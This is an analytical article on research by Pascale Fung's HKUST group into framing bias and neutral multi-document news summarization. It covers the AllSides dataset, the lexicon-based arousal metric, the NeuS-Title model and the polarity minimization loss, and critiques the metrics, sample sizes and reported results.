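# Pascale Fung's research on framing bias and neutral news summarization

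## Framing bias and the idea of a neutral news summary

Neutral news summarization is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program reads several reports of one event, from outlets with different politics, and writes a short summary that keeps the facts and removes the slant. Nayeon Lee, Yejin Bang, Tiezheng Yu, Andrea Madotto and Pascale Fung, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), defined the task in *NeuS* (2022) and provided a dataset, a way of scoring summaries and a first model.

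*Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (Bang, Lee and Fung, 2023) kept the same task as the first paper but also trained the model to turn left-leaning articles into right-leaning ones and the reverse. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Fung and two co-authors, 2024) instead examined the political slant in text that language models write themselves. Fung, the last author on all three papers, directed HKUST's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research from 2018 to 2024 and is now co-founder and Chief Research & Innovation Officer of the research company AMI Labs.

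### Two forms of framing bias

The idea of a frame comes from sociology and media studies. Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) dealt with the schemes people use to make sense of what is happening around them. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that journalists frame an event by selecting parts of it and making them prominent, so that the text favors one account of what the problem is and who caused it. Lee and colleagues draw on both and use the term broadly, for any technique that affects how people perceive information. They limit their study to bias that a reader can find in the text of a news report. This excludes the related effects of agenda-setting (the press's influence on which problems readers think important) and priming (its influence on the context in which readers judge an event).

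Framing bias is slant that comes from which information a report includes and how it words that information. A report can be biased in this way even if every sentence in it is true. Informational framing bias comes from the choice of what to include or leave out, while lexical framing bias comes from word choice. Bang and colleagues give the example of one outlet writing "protest" where another writes "riot".

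Lee and colleagues illustrate the two forms by comparing headlines, which are short and which they consider representative of the slant in the articles below them. One set concerns the Trump administration's decision in 2019 to hold back military aid to Ukraine, shortly before Trump telephoned the Ukrainian president. The left-leaning and center headlines reported the hold and its timing. The right-leaning headline gave the administration's claim that the aid had "stalled over corruption concerns" and added that the administration "decries media 'frenzy'". Lee and colleagues class both as informational bias because they consider the corruption concerns speculative and the complaint about the media tangential. They class "stalled" as lexical bias because it sounds more negative than "hold".

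That reading is plausible, but it depends on first deciding what the story is about. The right-leaning headline also leaves out the phone call, which is arguably the larger informational choice. Lee and colleagues do not mention this omission; they found informational bias mainly in added material. A defender of the headline could answer that any fair account should include the administration's stated reason, and that the other outlets hinted at a motive by placing the hold next to the call. The definition of informational bias does not settle this dispute, because someone must decide which facts are central before calling the others tangential.

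The second set is about a killing in Portland in 2020. Police suspected Michael Reinoehl of shooting a right-wing demonstrator dead, and then shot Reinoehl dead during the arrest. The left-leaning headline uses "suspect" and "protester", while the right-leaning one uses "gunman" and "victim". Calling Reinoehl a "gunman" rather than a "suspect" presents him as guilty, and calling the demonstrator a "victim" rather than a "protester" invites sympathy for him. Lee and colleagues present the pair as lexical bias. But the headlines also report different events. The left-leaning and center outlets led with the suspect's death, and the right-leaning outlet led with the earlier shooting.

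The news site AllSides wrote a title for each set as the neutral version. Its Ukraine title nearly matches the left-leaning and center headlines. Its Portland title leads with the earlier shooting, as the right-leaning outlet did, and shares that outlet's statement that the shooter "appeared to target" the dead man. So "neutral" in this material means neither the midpoint between two slanted versions nor the center outlet's version.

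### From the AllSides roundup to a task for a machine

John Gable, a former Republican campaign worker and early Netscape employee, and Scott McDonald founded AllSides in 2012, according to Amos Barshad's *Bias Busters* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The site publishes roundups, each with a short staff-written summary above side-by-side articles on the same event from left, center and right outlets. A small team of people who identify as left, right and center chooses the stories and writes the summaries daily, according to the site's guide to the process (AllSides, 2026). According to an older version of the guide, the summary should give the essential facts, who is involved, and where the media and public figures seem to stand.

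Lee and colleagues saw the main weakness of this service as the human time it required. A handful of editors can cover only a few stories a day, whereas a model could in principle write a roundup for any event with enough coverage. That limit has since eased. Gable and Brechter (2025), in *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI*, report that AllSides editors occasionally start from a machine-written draft, which they check and edit before publication. The aggregator Ground News publishes about thirty thousand AI summaries a day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025).

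In the formal task, a model receives several articles on one event, with varying degrees and directions of political bias, and must write a summary that retains the salient information and minimizes framing bias. These two requirements conflict, because a summary with almost nothing in it would have almost no slant.

An example from the dataset shows what a neutral summary should look like. In 2019 Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee requested documents from 81 people and bodies close to Trump. The left-leaning article described the requests as part of an investigation into possible obstruction of justice, corruption and abuse of power. The center article mentioned business dealings and contacts with Vladimir Putin. The right-leaning article called the Democrats "desperate" and the earlier Russia inquiry a waste of taxpayers' money. AllSides' summary reports a broad probe, the 81 requests,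 and three subjects of inquiry: Trump's business dealings, interactions with Russia, and possible obstruction. The editors left out the right-leaning outlet's view that the probe was pointless, evidently because they considered it opinion. A conservative reader might say that the partisan quarrel over the probe was itself part of the news.

Most earlier attempts to counter media bias changed only how coverage was displayed. Google News and Yahoo News list articles from several outlets, and researchers had built tools that sort coverage by viewpoint or by country. Lee and colleagues object that these approaches rely on readers to open several articles, resist the framing in each and extract the common facts. A neutral summary spares readers that work, but it may also hide what the outlets disagree about, which readers can see by comparing headlines. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 paper tests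 whether readers are better off with the summary. Both report human judgments of which of two summaries is more biased, but neither measures what people believe after reading one.

For training and testing, Lee and colleagues collected the left, center and right articles on each event from AllSides.com, with their headlines and the site's neutral summary and title. The most frequent topics are elections, the White House, politics in general, coronavirus and immigration. The researchers had to discard events for which AllSides did not offer all three articles, which excludes the most drastic kind of informational bias, where one side of the press ignores a story. AllSides sometimes publishes "lopsided" roundups for such cases.

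The size of the dataset is uncertain. Lee and colleagues report 3,564 triplets (10,692 articles), but their split of 2,276 for training and validation and 1,188 for testing adds up to only 3,464. They describe the first part as two thirds of the whole, which would be 2,376, so 2,276 is probably a typo. That would not explain why Bang and colleagues give 3,066 triplets for the same dataset a year later. The two papers' results may still be comparable, because the 2023 results table repeats the 2022 bias scores for the source articles and the older models exactly, which suggests that the test set stayed the same.

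### What "neutral" can mean

Journalists have never agreed on one meaning of objectivity. *Objectivity in Newsmaking* (Zampa, 2016) distinguishes traditions that ask reporters to separate fact from opinion, to report what is true, or to present all positions evenly without taking a stance. "Neutral" also has several meanings, and a text can fit any one of them without fitting the others. It can describe a summary's wording, its balance between opposing sides or its place at the political center. Readers may also take it to mean that the summary is accurate.

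Sober wording is the aspect of neutrality that is easiest to check by machine. The group's arousal score does roughly this by adding up the intensity of emotionally charged words that do not appear in the AllSides summary. But calm wording can still slant a story. "Officials delayed the aid over concerns about corruption" is not sensational, but a reader who saw only that sentence would not learn of the phone call.

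Center outlets can be biased too. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) explains that a center rating means only that an outlet does not predictably tilt toward liberals or conservatives. Such an outlet may lean left one day and right the next, or omit important perspectives from both sides. Lee and colleagues agree that center outlets have framing bias, since all editors make choices, so they use the center article as one more input and never as the target summary.

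AllSides does not rate outlets for accuracy, and its editors typically do not fact-check the stories in a roundup. Lee and colleagues argue that automatic fact-checking cannot simply replace media bias detection, because there is no reliable store of truth to check a slanted text against. That is a fair point about slant, but it leaves the task without any test of the underlying claims, so a perfectly neutral summary will repeat any error that all three outlets share.

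Fung and her co-authors write that journalists always exercise editorial judgment, so they aim for a comprehensive summary of articles from different leanings rather than a "gold standard" neutral article. Yet their method treats one AllSides summary of each event as the standard. The model is trained to reproduce that summary, and its output scores higher the more closely it resembles it. Another equally fair editor might have led the Portland story with Reinoehl's death, but a model that did so would score lower.

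One could defend the choice of AllSides as a referee because of its procedure. The site states that everyone is biased, including its own staff, and it settles its wording through review and discussion across party lines. On this view, a neutral text is one that a politically mixed group can agree to publish. This is perhaps the most defensible sense of "neutral" here, but it gives the group's target summaries a narrower authority than the phrase "expert-written" in the 2022 paper implies, since AllSides describes its team as "far from experts on everything". A model trained on these summaries also takes no part in the discussions and can only imitate the kind of sentence they produced.

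Balance between sides has drawn the heaviest criticism from journalism scholars, who call it false balance when a report treats both sides of a dispute as having equally good evidence and they do not. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, reviews this literature. The familiar cases come from science, such as a 2018 BBC radio debate on whether climate change is real, but Terzian also discusses a political case from a study by Hughes and colleagues. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals, and public documents contradicted them. The BBC's main television bulletin presented the claim and a rebuttal from the Labour leader without saying that the claim was wrong. The BBC reported that only on its website.

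Terzian explains how such reports mislead. People who cannot examine the evidence on a question reasonably look at what others believe about it. When a report gives two sides equal standing, they infer that informed opinion is split and conclude that they should suspend judgment or settle somewhere in the middle. This reasoning is sound enough when the split is real, but when it is not, the format causes the harm. Terzian therefore considers balance a framing choice, which would mean that a balanced summary has not escaped framing bias.

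This applies only partly to neutral summarization. The task does not require equal space for each side, and the AllSides summary of the 81 document requests did not give it. Much of the material also concerns political events whose facts nobody disputes. But the dataset's topics include climate change, voter fraud and COVID-19 misinformation, where one side may be wrong. When articles contradict each other, a model can repeat both claims, omit the disputed point or choose one claim, but it cannot determine from its inputs which claim has better evidence. Science journalism addresses this problem with weight-of-evidence reporting, which gives each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites research in which newspaper articles of this kind limited the damage from misleading reports. To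 follow this approach, a summarizer would need knowledge from outside the three articles.

Lee and colleagues do not discuss false balance by name. The closest they come is recommending that an automatic summary always appear with references to its sources, because automation may replace an outlet's known bias with a new one from the training data or the model. Bang and colleagues repeat the advice and suggest that the system could assist human editors. The safeguard is sensible and would let a suspicious reader catch an invented or one-sided sentence, but it is weak against false balance. Readers cannot tell from three partisan articles which one is right, and the BBC's hospital correction reached only the people who clicked through to it. The advice also leaves readers with the work of comparing sources, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

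The public seems to want something like what the group set out to build. Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'* reports 2022 surveys in which 76 percent of American adults thought that journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, while 55 percent of journalists thought that not every side always deserves it. Some researchers have since pursued the opposite goal. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a method for summaries that preserve a journalist's morally charged wording, arguing that it conveys a judgment about events and people. That seems the better aim for an opinion column or a report on an atrocity.

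This research covers English-language news, mostly from American outlets. Lee and colleagues note that partisanship in their data means domestic American politics, and that they have not studied other languages or international coverage. The design of the task is also limiting, since it uses one article from the left, one from the right and one from the center. These categories are harder to apply in countries with five or six serious parties. Even AllSides' editor-in-chief, Henry Brechter, told Barshad that its present system is "too confined to the left/right binary".

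## Measuring framing bias by counting emotionally charged words

To compare summarization models, Lee and colleagues needed to quantify how slanted each summary was. They measured polarity, which is how positive or negative a text's language is. In the headlines they compared, both added information and loaded wording tended to make a person or policy look better or worse, so they expected emotional language to be a good indicator of both informational and lexical framing bias.

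Polarity alone would be a misleading measure of framing bias, because an accurate report of a terror attack in Pakistan, or of a drone strike that killed ten people, has to use negative words. Lee and colleagues therefore measure relative polarity, which is how much emotional language a summary adds beyond what is in the neutral target, the AllSides summary of the same event. If the AllSides editors wrote "riot", a model can use the word too without raising its score.

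### The word list and the formula

The emotional ratings come from the VAD lexicon, which Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada built by crowdsourcing and described in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (2018). Native English speakers looked at four words at a time and picked the ones with the most and the least valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) or dominance (control). Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight groups, and at least six people judged each group. A word's score is the share of times people picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. "Love" has a valence of 1.000 and "toxic" 0.008. "Homicide" has an arousal of 0.973 and "napping" 0.046. Since "homicide" is an ordinary word in a police report, the ratings need some correction for the topic.

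The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove every word of the summary that also appears in the neutral target.
2. Keep only the remaining words with a valence above 0.65 (positive) or below 0.35 (negative).
3. Add up the arousal ratings of the positive words and, separately, of the negative words. The two totals together are the summary's arousal score.
4. Average the scores over all events in the test set.

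With *v* for valence and *a* for arousal, the score of one summary is:

arousal score = Σ *a*(*w*), over all words *w* in the summary but not in the target with *v*(*w*) > 0.65 or *v*(*w*) < 0.35

A lower score counts as less biased. Dominance plays no part.

*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives ratings for several words from coverage of a 2021 court ruling on the Texas abortion law. The left-leaning article called the law "controversial" (valence 0.27, arousal 0.89) and the ruling a "blow" to abortion rights advocates (0.32, 0.75). Both words have a valence below the 0.35 limit, so if a summary used both and its target used neither, they would add their combined arousal of 1.64. The center article's word for the law, "curb", has a valence of 0.47 and adds nothing. "Allows", from the right-leaning article, has a valence of 0.70 and would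 add 0.43 as a positive word, although few readers would find it emotional.

The actual AllSides summary changes this result because it reports that left and center sources often framed the law as controversial. The word "controversial" is therefore in the target and drops out in step 1, which leaves 0.75 for "blow". A model's summary could thus call the law controversial without attribution and without changing its score, even though AllSides only attributed that description to the sources.

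"Stalled" is a harder case for the metric. Lee and colleagues label it as lexical bias in their Ukraine headlines and, at the end of their paper, cite it as an example of the subtle bias that models still miss. But its valence is 0.37, so step 2 removes it. Even if it passed the filter, its arousal of 0.25 would add little to the score. The omission is sometimes reasonable, because "stalled" is not always slanted. AllSides itself wrote in 2021 that negotiations over President Biden's spending bill had stalled. Whether the word is fair depends on what it describes, but the lexicon gives it the same scores in every context.

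Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, suggests cut-offs of roughly 0.33 and 0.67 for low and high valence, but also accepts 0.2 and 0.8, or a single cut-off at 0.5. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, the 1.64 in the Texas example would fall to zero. With a single cut-off at 0.5, both "curb" and "stalled" would count.

Lee and colleagues chose a word list over a trained sentiment classifier, which takes context into account, because a list is easier to interpret. Anyone can see which words produced a score, whereas a neural classifier gives a result without showing the reasons. They also wanted to capture differences between near-synonyms, such as "dead" and "murdered", which have separate ratings in the lexicon. The case for interpretability is strong, and interpretability makes the errors above easy to find. The sensitivity to near-synonyms is more limited, because it disappears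 when the words have mid-range valence.

The results also depend on the choice of lexicon. For the 13,915 words that Mohammad's lexicon shares with an older one by Warriner and colleagues, the arousal ratings correlate at only 0.615. Mohammad's ratings are probably better. When Mohammad split the judgments at random into two halves, the arousal scores from the halves correlated at 0.90, against 0.69 for the older lexicon. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a larger version, with more than 55,000 words and phrases.

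The ratings can also be wrong for words in political news, because each rating mostly reflects a word's most common meaning. Mohammad mentions that people associate "party" with joy, but in an article about Congress the word usually means the Democrats or the Republicans. Mohammad advises users to check the most frequent words in their material and remove unsuitable entries, but Lee and colleagues do not mention doing so.

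### How well the score matches human judgment

Lee and colleagues tested the metric on 50 pairs of machine-written summaries. The summaries in each pair covered the same event, but one had a higher arousal score. Three raters per pair chose the text they believed to be "more biased toward one side or the other side", and the majority decided. The raters were graduate students from eight countries, including China, Iran, Italy and Canada. The researchers excluded Americans, and all the raters said they had no leaning in US politics. Before starting, the raters read a definition of framing bias and saw the headline examples.

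The raters' majority choice matched the metric's in 40 of 50 pairs (80 percent), where guessing would match about 25. The paper also reports a Spearman correlation of 0.636 (p < 0.001). This adds little to the first figure, because it compares two sets of choices between two texts. If each set splits about evenly, 80 percent agreement already implies a correlation of about 0.6.

So the score is related to what people perceive as bias. With 50 pairs, however, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. The paper also does not report how far apart the scores in each pair were. Agreeing that a summary scoring 8 is more biased than one scoring 2 is easier than ranking two that score 2.9 and 2.5, and the scores of the group's own models differ by similarly small amounts.

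Raters without a stake in American politics are less likely to call a text biased merely because it criticizes a side they support, but they may miss signals that an American would notice at once, such as the difference between "abortion law" and "heartbeat law". Because the raters gave one overall judgment per pair, the test cannot show whether the score tracks informational bias as well as it tracks wording.

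### Weaknesses that follow from the formula

Because the score is a sum, longer texts tend to score higher. As a reference point for the models, Lee and colleagues give the source articles' score of 10.40, but that figure covers all three articles together, so part of the drop from 10.40 to a summary's score comes from shortening the text. Length probably also affects the comparison between models. Two older models trained on a different news dataset score 7.51 and 8.61, and Lee and colleagues suspect that invented content is a major reason. But for a story about Trump's tax returns, the model that scored 7.51 wrote seven sentences, while AllSides and the group's own baseline wrote one each. Mohammad recommends averages or percentages for text analysis, and warns against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the ratings of its words. An average would remove most of the length effect,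 but one loaded phrase might then barely change the score of a long, otherwise unemotional summary.

The score also does not distinguish left from right. The positive and negative totals show whether the charged words are pleasant or unpleasant, but not whom they favor. A summary that quotes one angry sentence from each party is more balanced than a summary that quotes only one party, but it will usually score higher. Liu and colleagues calculated summed arousal for the AllSides articles and found averages of 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.29 for center ones and 7.42 for right-leaning ones. The difference between left and center is statistically significant but only about 3 percent, and the other differences are not significant. They interpret these results as evidence that partisan outlets have distinct "emotional fingerprints", but acknowledge in an appendix that there is "no clear relation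 between sentiment and political polarity".

The arousal score does not penalize omission, so an empty summary would get a perfect score of zero. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) came close to showing this in practice in *AdvSumm*. They trained a summarizer while deliberately disturbing its internal representation of the articles, and varied the strength of the disturbance. At the highest strength, the arousal score fell from 3.26 to 0.45, the best in their paper, but ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the target, fell from 44.81 to 14.52. The arousal score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of content, and Lee and colleagues do report ROUGE and a similar measure, BLEU, with it.

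Word overlap is a weak safeguard against politically important omissions, though. One of Gupta and colleagues' summaries describes a shooting at a Texas church in which a gunman killed two people. It adds three wounded people who do not appear in the center article printed beside it, and omits that a volunteer on the church's security team shot the gunman dead. That may be the most important fact in the story for anyone following the American debate on guns, but omitting it cannot raise the arousal score.

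Finally, the score depends on a single reference text. If AllSides wrote "killing" and a model writes "homicide", the model's word would presumably count in full, although both report the same act. Copying the reference always gives a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues describe a summary about the end of DACA, a program that protected young undocumented immigrants from deportation. Its text was identical to AllSides's, but its title was "Trump to End DACA" where AllSides had "Reports Say DACA Is Over". The positive arousal score was zero, which they consider clearly wrong given the title. That seems too strong, since the model's title is hardly emotional, but the title does present as settled what AllSides had attributed to reports, and the formula cannot measure that difference.

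### An outside test by Lei and Huang

*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) provides the most useful outside check, because it compares the arousal score with another automatic measure and with human ratings. Lei and Huang's own method extracts the events in the three articles and builds a graph of how they relate, such as which event caused another and which events appear in more than one article. The graph also marks events that an article presents as morally good or bad. A language model receives the articles and the graph, with the graph supplied both as text and as a learned numerical input, so that it can tell shared facts from one outlet's additions.

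Lei and Huang use the arousal score for lexical bias and add a polarization score for informational bias. They trained a classifier to label articles as left, center or right. A summary's polarization score is the combined probability the classifier assigns to left and right. The classifier is fairly accurate on articles, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.19. But the measure equates "center" with "unbiased", which both AllSides and Lee and colleagues reject. The two scores can also conflict. A model trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories had a fairly low arousal score of 3.16 but one of the highest polarization scores, 76.67.

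Two graduate students who described themselves as politically center rated summaries from six systems without knowing which system had produced each one. They scored lexical and informational bias from 0 to 2 and answered yes-or-no questions about content and language. Lei and Huang converted the results to percentages, where higher is always better. NeuS-Title, the Hong Kong group's 2022 model, generates a neutral title before the summary. LED and Llama-2 are openly available models that Lei and Huang trained on the AllSides data, with and without the graph.

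| System | Arousal score (lower is better) | Polarization score (lower is better) | Human rating: lexical | Human rating: informational | Human rating: important content recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | 38.51 | 85.90 | 88.46 | 68.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.34 | 75.86 | 80.77 | 79.49 | 97.43 |
| LED | 2.45 | 31.97 | 81.58 | 78.20 | 73.68 |
| LED with graph | 1.97 | 28.14 | 92.10 | 85.90 | 78.95 |
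| Llama-2 | 2.81 | 30.30 | 83.33 | 84.61 | 74.36 |
| Llama-2 with graph | 2.46 | 27.89 | 91.02 | 89.74 | 87.18 |

The arousal score ranks the systems much as the raters did for lexical bias, except that LED without the graph comes second on arousal and fifth with the raters. The polarization score agrees less with the raters. They ranked NeuS-Title second best on informational bias, but the classifier ranked it second worst.

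GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has more than twice the arousal score of NeuS-Title, but the human raters found a much smaller difference. On their scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4 averaged about 1.62 for lexical bias and 1.59 for informational bias, while NeuS-Title did better, with about 1.72 and 1.77. Length may explain part of the larger gap in arousal scores, since GPT-4's summaries seem to have contained more content.

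GPT-4 was clearly better on content. The raters found that it recovered the important content in 97.43 percent of cases, against 68.42 percent for NeuS-Title, and that 89.74 percent of its summaries were free of invented material, against 71.79 percent for NeuS-Title. The missing content also makes NeuS-Title's good rating on informational bias less meaningful, because the raters were asked whether a summary contained biased information, and a summary that left out something important could still be rated fully neutral.

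The sample is small. According to the paper's appendix, the raters judged summaries for 50 randomly chosen events, and their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). However, the printed percentages fit about 39 events, not 50. For example, 71.79 percent is 28 of 39. If the sample was 39 events, GPT-4 and NeuS-Title differ by only 4 of 78 possible points on lexical bias.

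The automatic comparison is also open to some doubt. Lei and Huang tested on 307 events, whereas the 2022 paper used 1,188, yet their arousal figures for NeuS-Title are identical to the 2022 ones, so they probably copied them. The older models they reran all scored lower than in 2022. NeuS-Title might have too, which would widen its lead over GPT-4. Lei and Huang's training, validation and test sets total 3,066 events, the same number that Bang and colleagues gave in 2023. Bang and colleagues may therefore also have used the smaller dataset and copied the older scores, in which case the matching numbers in their results table are not evidence of a shared test set.

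Lei and Huang conclude from GPT-4's results that powerful language models still carry ideological bias into their summaries. But their prompt only asked GPT-4 to summarize the text and did not mention neutrality, while NeuS-Title had been trained on thousands of AllSides articles. With the same prompt, the older GPT-3.5 had an arousal score of 5.52 and a polarization score of 77.25. Adding a single AllSides summary to the prompt as an example of style lowered these scores to 4.08 and 44.29. Also adding instructions to reason about events and their relations lowered them further, to 3.62 and 32.37, but the one example accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement.

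## Training a model to write neutral summaries

A program that summarizes several articles should favor what they have in common, and much informational bias is material that only one outlet added. An ordinary summarizer might therefore remove some slant as a by-product. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared four existing systems with two they trained on the AllSides dataset. Lower arousal scores are better, and higher BLEU and ROUGE-1 F1 scores mean the wording is closer to that of the AllSides summary.

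| System | Training material | Arousal score | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank | none | 4.76 | 12.21 | 33.60 |
| BART-CNN | single news stories with summaries | 3.32 | 10.49 | 33.76 |
| Pegasus-Multi | groups of news stories with summaries | 7.51 | 6.12 | 30.03 |
| BART-Multi | groups of news stories with summaries | 8.61 | 4.24 | 23.01 |
| NeuS-FT | AllSides articles | 2.85 | 11.67 | 36.76 |
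| NeuS-Title | AllSides articles and titles | 2.53 | 12.05 | 35.49 |

LexRank ranks sentences by how similar they are to the others and copies the top ones. The remaining systems write their own text, and all but Pegasus-Multi are versions of BART, a pretrained language model with 406 million parameters.

Lee and colleagues conclude that LexRank and BART-CNN reduce informational bias by selecting shared content, but that summarizers, especially LexRank, cannot deal with slanted wording. In summarizing coverage of House Democrats' request for Trump's tax returns, both systems included a sentence about the party's battle to "check a defiant President", while AllSides reported only the request.

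The first half of that conclusion does not always hold. For the story about the 81 document requests, LexRank returned only the right-leaning article's complaints about "desperate" Democrats and a wasteful Russia inquiry, and did not mention the requests. LexRank has the highest BLEU score in the table, so a system can match AllSides' wording relatively well on average and still repeat one outlet's opinions.

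Training on AllSides summaries helped less than one might expect. NeuS-FT scores only 0.47 below BART-CNN, which had no training in neutrality. Lee and colleagues noticed that NeuS-FT often copies sentences from its sources. Its entire summary of the 81 requests was the right-leaning article's sentence about the waste of taxpayers' money.

### Writing the title first

Headlines tend to show an article's slant, so Lee and colleagues hypothesized that a model would do better if it neutralized the title first and then used the neutral title to guide the longer text, as NeuS-Title does.

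BART's input is a single text containing the left, center and right articles, with one marker before each headline and another before each article body. The target has the same layout, with the AllSides title followed by the AllSides summary. BART generates one word at a time, basing each word on everything it has generated so far, so the title influences the whole summary. The researchers shuffle the three articles for each event because the model might otherwise learn a shortcut from their order.

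The arousal score fell from 2.85 to 2.53, or about 11 percent. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so nobody knows how much of this difference a second run would show. Unlike NeuS-FT, NeuS-Title also receives the source headlines, and no experiment separates the benefit of that extra input from the benefit of writing the title first.

Lee and colleagues describe NeuS-Title as better on every measure except faithfulness to the sources, but the ROUGE-1 F1 score in their appendix falls slightly, from 36.76 to 35.49. Recall (how much of the AllSides summary's wording the model recovers) rose from 35.11 to 36.07, so the other component of F1, precision (how much of the model's wording is in the AllSides summary), probably fell. If so, NeuS-Title wrote more words that AllSides had not used, which makes its lower arousal score slightly more impressive, since such words can only raise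 the score.

The sample outputs are mixed. NeuS-Title's summary of the story about the 81 requests covered the requests and left out the right-leaning outlet's opinion. But it named the wrong House committee and did not mention what the Democrats were investigating.

In another story, the State Department had barred Gordon Sondland, the US ambassador to the European Union, from testifying in the impeachment inquiry. NeuS-FT included Trump's complaint about a "kangaroo court" but no Democratic response. NeuS-Title included the Democrats' accusation that the administration was blocking witnesses but left out Trump's complaint. AllSides mentioned both the clash with House Democrats and Trump's remark. Each model gave only one side's reaction, a kind of informational bias that the arousal score cannot detect.

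Lee and colleagues found that the generated titles were sometimes inaccurate and that these errors carried over into the summaries. They suggested improving title generation as a next step, but in its next paper the group changed the training objective instead.

### The polarity minimization loss

NeuS-Title learns neutrality only by imitating AllSides. The group had tried to address slant more directly a year earlier. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) trained BART to write a center outlet's article from a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. They also trained it to recognize sentences containing propaganda techniques such as name-calling. With this second task, the share of outputs that repeated a biased phrase from the sources fell from 42 to 23 percent on a test set of 100 events. A similar task based on fake news raised the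 share to 54 percent.

In 2023, Bang and colleagues trained BART to write AllSides summaries while also learning a second task, generating the right-leaning article on an event from the left-leaning one and vice versa. They call the loss for this second task a polarity minimization loss. "Polarity" here means political side, whereas in the 2022 paper it meant positive or negative language.

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. The full loss is:

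L = L_MDS + λ · L_polar

- L_MDS is the ordinary summarization loss (MDS stands for multi-document summarization). The model reads all the articles on an event and predicts the AllSides summary word by word. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over those words, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next word.
- L_polar is the same calculation for a different task. The model reads one article and predicts, word by word, the article from the opposing side.
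- λ sets the weight of the second task relative to the first. Bang and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5.

They suspect this exercise forces the model to concentrate on what the two sides share. One of their examples is Trump's visit to a church near the White House during the George Floyd protests. The left-leaning headline was about officers firing tear gas at "peaceful protesters" for a "photo op", while in the right-leaning one Trump "pays homage" to a church "burned in riots". A model that reads the left-leaning article can predict that the other one will mention Trump and a visit, but has little basis for predicting "homage". It would therefore learn most about the facts that appear in both.

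The argument is plausible but indirect, because L_polar does not measure slant or reward neutral sentences. A model that minimized this term perfectly would write partisan articles very well. It could also lower the loss by learning what each side typically adds to a story instead of what the two sides share. Since the opposing article contains details that are missing from the input, the task may also encourage the model to invent content. Bang and colleagues mention this risk but report no faithfulness score.

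The researchers also looked for pairs of articles that differed strongly. Two variants use left-right pairs with a large difference in valence or in arousal, according to the VAD lexicon. A third, LR-INFO, uses left-right pairs with many words that appear in only one of the two articles. Two more variants, whose names begin with LRC, also allow pairs that include the center article.

Bang and colleagues use the number of unshared words to measure how much the information in articles differs, but this number also reflects differences in wording. If one article has "protest" and the other "riot", both words count. Long articles also tend to have more unshared words than short ones.

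### Lower scores, and what they cost

The next table gives the paper's main comparison and each variant's average arousal score across the four values of λ, calculated from the full results in the appendix.

| Model | Arousal score | Average over four weights | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | – | 12.05 |
| LR-VALENCE | 2.48 | 2.48 | 10.62 |
| LR-AROUSAL | 1.80 | 2.11 | 8.84 |
| LR-INFO | 1.78 | 2.13 | 9.31 |
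| LRC-AROUSAL | 1.97 | 2.31 | 9.66 |
| LRC-INFO | 1.97 | 2.15 | 10.18 |

The best variant, LR-INFO, had an arousal score of 1.78, about 30 percent lower than NeuS-Title's 2.53. Bang and colleagues describe this as a 7 percent reduction, which understates it. They seem to have compared each model with the source articles' score of 10.40. LR-INFO is about 83 percent below that score and NeuS-Title about 76 percent below it, so the 7 is a difference in percentage points.

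BLEU fell too, from 12.05 to 9.31. Bang and colleagues give more weight to BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words rather than their exact form, because a neutral rewrite should often use different words. BERTScore hardly changed, from 70.50 to 70.19. Their preference is reasonable, but BERTScore does not separate good summaries from bad ones very well here, since even BART-Multi, which invents content, scores 61.06. BLEU also penalizes summaries that are too short, and shorter summaries tend to have lower arousal scores. Bang and colleagues do not report the length of their outputs, so the improvement in arousal scores may come partly from shorter summaries.

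The effect of the loss looks fairly robust, since 18 of the 20 combinations of variant and weight had an arousal score below 2.53. All 20 had a lower BLEU than NeuS-Title, but the drop was sometimes small. LRC-INFO with a weight of 1.5 had an arousal score of 2.14, a BLEU of 11.78 and a slightly higher BERTScore than NeuS-Title. This is arguably the best compromise in the paper, although it appears only in the appendix.

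The finer conclusions have less support. Bang and colleagues write that the loss works best when the pairs differ in information, but LR-INFO beats LR-AROUSAL by only 0.02 in the main results and does slightly worse on average. They also conclude that pairing the two extremes works better than including the center. This holds for the arousal variants, but LR-INFO and LRC-INFO have almost the same average. The scores also move unevenly as the weight changes. LR-AROUSAL goes from 2.13 to 2.35, then down to 1.80 and back up to 2.17, which suggests that chance accounts for a few tenths of a point. The main table uses test-set scores and mostly shows each variant at its best weight, so its lowest figures are probably somewhat too low.

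The exception is LR-VALENCE, which appears at 2.48 although a different weight gave 2.34. Lei and Huang conclude that their graph-based method outperforms earlier work, but they list the 2023 paper at 2.48, the result of its weakest variant. LR-INFO's 1.78 is lower than the 1.97 of Lei and Huang's best model, so the 2023 loss still performs better on this measure.

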